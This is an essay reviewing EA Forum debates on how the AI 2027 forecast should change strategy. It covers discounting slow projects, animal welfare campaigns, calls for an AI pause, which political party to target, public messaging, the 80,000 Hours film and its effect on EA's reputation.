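Ord used his own work as an example. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, he had thought there was no time to write another. A book takes about five years to have a real impact, and he put the chance of transformative AI within that time at about one in five, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guessed that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives first, because people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He thought that most of the world was preparing too little for transformative AI to arrive early, but that people already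 working on AI risk might be neglecting slower projects such as founding organisations or new research fields.

One commenter agreed with much of this but thought most people should focus on short timelines, partly because work designed for an early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work designed for a late AGI is less likely to be useful if it comes early. The commenter gave a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years. If that is the cut-off, Ord's book keeps half its value instead of four fifths, and the forecasts of November 2026 suggest an even larger discount. A project several times better than the alternatives could still be the better choice after this discount, but one only slightly better could not.

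### How animal advocates reconsidered their strategy

Animal advocates were working through the same problem as a field. One Forum member compared their methods and found that they take very different lengths of time to help animals. Installing machines that stun animals before slaughter can help almost immediately, while moving hens out of cages can take years. A drop in beef consumption may take 18 to 22 months to affect cattle.

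The charity Anima International asked Ben West how transformative AI should affect animal welfare work. On 8 July, Lizka and West (2025) reported in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* that radical changes to the field were not yet warranted. They had spent only two or three days on the question and did not base their advice on AI 2027's dates. They were sceptical of most projects meant to help animals after AI has transformed the world, because nobody could confidently predict what those projects would do, or even whether they would help or harm.

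Lizka and West's advice on ordinary campaigns was less conservative. They expected little about the world to be the same by 2035, and saw no reason to assume that McDonald's would still honour a cage-free egg pledge after AI had upended the economy. They recommended heavily discounting benefits that arrive late. One estimate of the value of Anima's work in Poland was based on companies' commitments staying relevant for a median of 37 years. In an alternative that Lizka and West thought better reflected AI, though still oversimplified, the median was nine years, which removes about three quarters of the estimated value if the benefits are the same each year. As a very simple rule, they suggested ignoring any work that takes more than ten years to produce benefits.

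Lewis Bollard, a prominent funder of farm animal welfare, questioned discounting benefits after the transformation to almost nothing. He described six possible worlds in 2050. The pledge would be irrelevant in three of them, such as one in which no physical humans remain. It could still matter in the other three, where McDonald's survives radical change, AGI turns out to be more like the internet, or nobody builds AGI. West answered that even a world with a fully automated McDonald's would be very strange. He said companies already felt justified in abandoning their pledges when egg prices rose by about 40%, and a complete change in the global order would give them a better excuse. He argued that advocates should not assume the pledge would keep its value, though he did not claim it would certainly fail.

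Ignoring all benefits after a fixed date reduces the value of even quick interventions. Grilo estimated that donations to the Shrimp Welfare Project, which provides stunning equipment to shrimp producers, start helping animals after about 1.6 years and continue to help them for ten more. Counting only the next ten years leaves 84% of the benefit, while counting only the next five leaves 34%. Grilo preferred to discount future benefits much less, because he found Erdil's later dates more convincing.

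*Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* came out after the review, probably later that summer, and does cite AI 2027. Its writer recommended the scenario to readers who wanted a concrete story, but based the case for short timelines on trends in AI progress and expert forecasts. The post lists six possible responses, including speeding up results, preparing for cheap cultivated meat and moving into AI safety. It warns that many corporate campaigns take three to five years, so advocates who want fast results cannot carry on as before. The writer considered speeding up a valid response but was least optimistic about it of the six, fearing it would make it less likely that factory farming would be abolished before transformative AI arrived. The writer had already moved from farmed animals towards AI safety, AI welfare and building the EA movement.

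The field had not settled the question by March 2026, when the Forum held a debate week on AGI and animals. Another member roughly estimated that AI made quick interventions perhaps three or four times more valuable relative to slower ones. On that estimate, a slow project that had looked five times as good as a quick one would still be slightly better.

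## What did the scenario mean for policy work and public persuasion?

Holly Elmore, who advocated a pause in AI development, believed that the case for one did not depend on a date. In the comments on *Enough about AI timelines*, one reader agreed that slowing AI down, ideally through an international treaty, was the plan that worked in the most possible futures. Others replied that even campaigners for a pause needed to know roughly when governments and companies would make the important decisions.

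### Which government will decide?

David Manheim agreed with Elmore that people discussed timelines too much, mainly with policy in mind. If the world faced 90% unemployment or a threat to human existence, he wrote, it needed the same policies whether it had five years or seven. He allowed that there were important political differences between the two, and tlevin thought these should shape everyone's strategy, including PauseAI's. It mattered whether the Trump administration would make the key choices about AI, and whether the eventual decision-makers would remember what people said in 2025. The latter affects how much public communication is worth compared with research or building organisations.

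OscarD's example was people who specialise in influencing one political party. The more likely they think it is that transformative AI will arrive by January 2029, when the current presidential term ends, the more they should concentrate on Republicans. After that, Democrats have roughly an even chance of holding the presidency. If q is the probability that the key decisions come before January 2029, the chance that a Republican president is in office for them is

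q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

That is 60% if q is 20%, and 90% if q is 80%. Someone at 60% has good reason to know people in both parties, while someone at 90% has much less reason to specialise in Democrats.

Counted from April 2025, the five and seven years that Manheim compares both end in the presidential term that begins in January 2029. But in AI 2027, the vote on whether to slow down takes place in late 2027, under the current administration. Moving the expected date from 2030 to 2027 therefore changes whom a campaigner has to persuade, even if the policy stays the same.

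David Kristoffersson also doubted that the policy would stay the same, because the right rules depend on what kind of AI exists. He wanted forecasts of the stages AI would pass through as well as of when AGI would arrive. Elmore replied that such forecasts were too coarse to plan around. She saw almost no chance of steering the technology in a better direction without first slowing it down.

In a late-2025 Forum discussion, one commenter more directly challenged her claim that a pause makes sense on any timeline. The commenter argued that even well-designed pause legislation could do significant harm if the AI it stopped would have helped the economy and medical research and would never have become a dangerous superintelligence. On this view, the case for a pause depends on how likely dangerous AI is in the near future, and so partly on timelines.

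### Is it too early to ask for a pause?

Kristoffersson also asked Elmore about an argument by the researcher Carl Shulman. In a July 2024 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Shulman had said that any willingness to pause would achieve much more later, and that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might give up the chance to pause when it mattered more. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, for example, slowing down for a few months is valuable because OpenBrain already has a dangerous AI to examine and replace.

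Elmore thought trying to time a campaign was overcomplicated. She argued that talking about a pause now would make the idea more acceptable and give people longer to consider it. A warning shot, meaning an alarming incident short of catastrophe, would help the cause mainly if people already knew that a pause could prevent such incidents. She expected PauseAI to gain influence through more time and conversation rather than use it up.

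Will Aldred made a similar argument, quoting Evan Hubinger's *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022). Hubinger rejected the idea that influence is a fixed stock to save for the right moment. He argued that American presidents who get laws through Congress find it easier to pass more, because people see them as able to get things done. Aldred concluded that winning a pause now would make later pauses more likely. But Hubinger's argument is about people who succeed. It is a weaker reason to campaign for a pause if the campaign fails, and might even be a reason to make smaller demands that campaigners can win.

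GideonF thought a pause in the very near future was very unlikely unless AI became a much bigger political issue. If it did, that would probably be close to the pivotal moment Shulman had in mind. GideonF expected campaigning before then to mostly prepare for that moment, and accepted that the approach carried real risks. This argument answers Shulman's remark about pausing too soon better than it answers Kristoffersson's version, which was about asking for a pause too soon. None of the three offered evidence from earlier campaigns to halt a technology.

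The scenario's team later joined the call for delay. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo, Larsen and four co-authors had proposed putting off superintelligence until 2040. Under the plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarised it on the Forum, the United States and China would agree to a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions, then spend a cautious decade solving alignment and spreading power over the technology widely. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) described the plan as a wish list, not a prediction. The deal would have to survive at least three American presidential elections, so its supporters, whatever their AI timelines, need allies in both parties.

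### Should campaigners publicise short timelines?

titotal, who would publish the long critique of the timelines model in June, could not see why people worried about AI safety wanted the public to believe in short timelines at all. An investor who accepted the dates but not the danger might rush to put money into AI companies, which would bring the danger closer. And if the dates proved wrong, people might stop listening to those who had announced them.

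Ben West had worried about the first problem before publishing a paper on AI progress, but said his fears had not really come true. He had met few people who sincerely expected, within five years, AI powerful enough to impose a global dictatorship and weren't frightened by it. Some venture capitalists concluded that AI companies' revenue would multiply, but they seemed to want to invest in start-ups building products on existing models, since most of their firms were too small to fund the leading developers. He hadn't noticed a jump in Nvidia's share price either. West acknowledged that the people who contacted him were probably not a representative sample.

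Later evidence on investment is just as informal. In the same late-2025 discussion, a participant who had read every analyst report they could find said that none seriously considered AGI, and that analysts expected AI to be a fairly ordinary extension of computers and the internet. If so, forecasts like AI 2027 did little to drive the investment boom, although private investors may have had reasons that analysts did not write down.

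Elmore shared titotal's doubts about the message. She thought campaigners should explain that AI development was dangerous and what people could do about it, but too often they presented a well-researched forecast of superintelligence and left the audience to infer both. She also thought forecasts caused panic and led people to quibble over dates. Another commenter compared this with tobacco and climate change, where opponents of regulation had used scientific uncertainty to argue for delay.

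tlevin replied that most people, including many who might take the most important decisions, did not yet believe that extreme AI capabilities could arrive within a decade. Research that gave such forecasts an empirical basis had already drawn attention from people in governments who had many other problems to deal with. Elmore thought tlevin was too focused on making a respectable case to elites, who would be more receptive once concern about AI was popular. tlevin agreed that there were many other good ways to reach both groups, but thought a specific forecast could help people who felt that disaster was vaguely inevitable and that they could do nothing about it.

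Ozzie Gooen saw AI 2027 as an attempt to describe precisely what a world with short timelines would look like, which raised many strategic questions, and he objected to treating it as just another predicted date. He also thought that most Forum members were already convinced and were not the main audience for such work. He thought Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA causes, might be a better target, because its large spending outside AI suggested to him that it was not convinced.

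### The vice president's answer

Vice President JD Vance soon read the scenario. On 15 May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Kokotajlo. Six days later, Douthat published a podcast interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), in which Vance said he was worried about AI and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He did not name the scenario, but Axios also reports that he had read it.

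Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. AI 2027 addresses that fear in its slowdown ending, where China does not stop and the United States still ends up with the AI that its makers can trust. Readers on LessWrong disagreed about what the exchange meant. One thought the scenario had completely failed to make the White House take a pause seriously. Another considered it an immense success that a vice president had not dismissed the idea, since Washington usually responded to any new technology by saying that America must beat China.

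Vance's other answers suggest that he had not adopted the scenario's view of the future. He expected fairly slow economic change, and pointed out that there were more bank tellers than when the cash machine was invented. He worried mainly about chatbots replacing human relationships and AI breaking cybersecurity. His remark about AI 2027 supports tlevin's claim that detailed forecasts attract attention in government, but it is not evidence that the scenario changed any policy.

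In *Cold War lessons for an Age of Superintelligence*, the American commentator Pethokoukis (2025) drew on AI 2027 to urge governments to study such scenarios, much as they had rehearsed nuclear confrontations, and to start talking to rivals about superintelligence. He supported public funding for alignment research. Unlike PauseAI, he opposed a pre-emptive pause, and he wanted faster permits for data centres and nuclear reactors.

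### Ten million views

80,000 Hours took the scenario to a much larger audience with *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the first long film from its new video team. It told newsletter subscribers in *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) that it was time for the broader public to join the conversation about fast AI progress. The team had expected the film to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 it had 8.9 million, according to Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025).

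The film cost about $160,000 including staff time, and people watched it for about 1.4 million hours, so each hour watched cost 11 cents. But an hour of watching may be less valuable than an hour of reading the 80,000 Hours website, since viewers are less likely to be in the organisation's target audience and probably pay less attention. Messinger estimated that it was worth between a third and a three-hundredth as much, which raises the cost to between 34 cents and $34 per equivalent hour of reading. Even the upper figure compared well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thought worthwhile.

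The team knew much less about what the film had achieved, as it had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards. When an animal advocate asked what the team was trying to measure, Messinger replied that it had not settled on a final measure and so did not know how much impact it was having. The film had brought the channel about 197,000 subscribers, and 97.3% of viewers who rated it gave it a like. Critical commenters called it too speculative or alarmist, or objected to how it framed rivalry between the United States and China. One critic complained that it did not make an argument.

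By March 2026 the film had passed ten million views. Messinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video* that the team felt it had been "circling around the central message" in its first two films. Its new film was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

### Did the publicity damage EA's reputation?

titotal's second fear, that wrong dates would cost advocates their credibility, returned to the Forum in late 2025. One member hoped that when the AI investment bubble burst, EA would examine its beliefs as it had after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by one of the movement's largest donors. The writer thought the crash might also damage EA's reputation by discrediting the idea that AGI was imminent, and compared the later dates that AI 2027's authors had begun to give with Elon Musk's repeated postponements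 of self-driving cars. In a survey that the post cited, 76% of AI experts thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

A commenter agreed that EA would probably lose some credibility, but thought many of those experts could still believe there was a 10% chance, which was enough to justify the movement's work on AI. Another replied that this depended on what the money could have achieved elsewhere, for instance in nuclear disarmament.

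Forum users also argued about whether forecasts such as AI 2027 deserved to be taken seriously at all. One sceptic called them collections of subjective guesses. A professional forecaster replied that judgement can improve on a trend line. For example, adding 15 months to a benchmark trend, because benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work, makes the forecast more subjective but probably better. The sceptic's own very low estimate of the chance of AGI was also a judgement. The sceptic accepted this, but argued that many readers had mistaken AI 2027 for something more scientific. In December 2025, AI 2027 added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

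In 2026 another member made the same complaint about the film, which 80,000 Hours had presented as based on research. This member had shown it to some acquaintances, who dismissed the channel as more AI hype and doom. One commenter replied that forecasters always list their caveats and readers always ignore them. Vasco Grilo answered that the uncertainty would have been harder to ignore with a title like "AI 2027–2047".

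The acquaintances' reaction is direct evidence that the film put some people off, but it is a single anecdote. The high share of likes does not contradict it, since people who distrust such films are less likely to watch and rate them. Nobody has measured whether the public trusts EA less because of AI 2027. titotal's prediction has not been fully tested either, because 2027 has not begun and the authors' forecasts have moved back towards that year. The authors still got press attention after they switched to later dates in 2025, and they gave Axios the first look at their plan for 2040.
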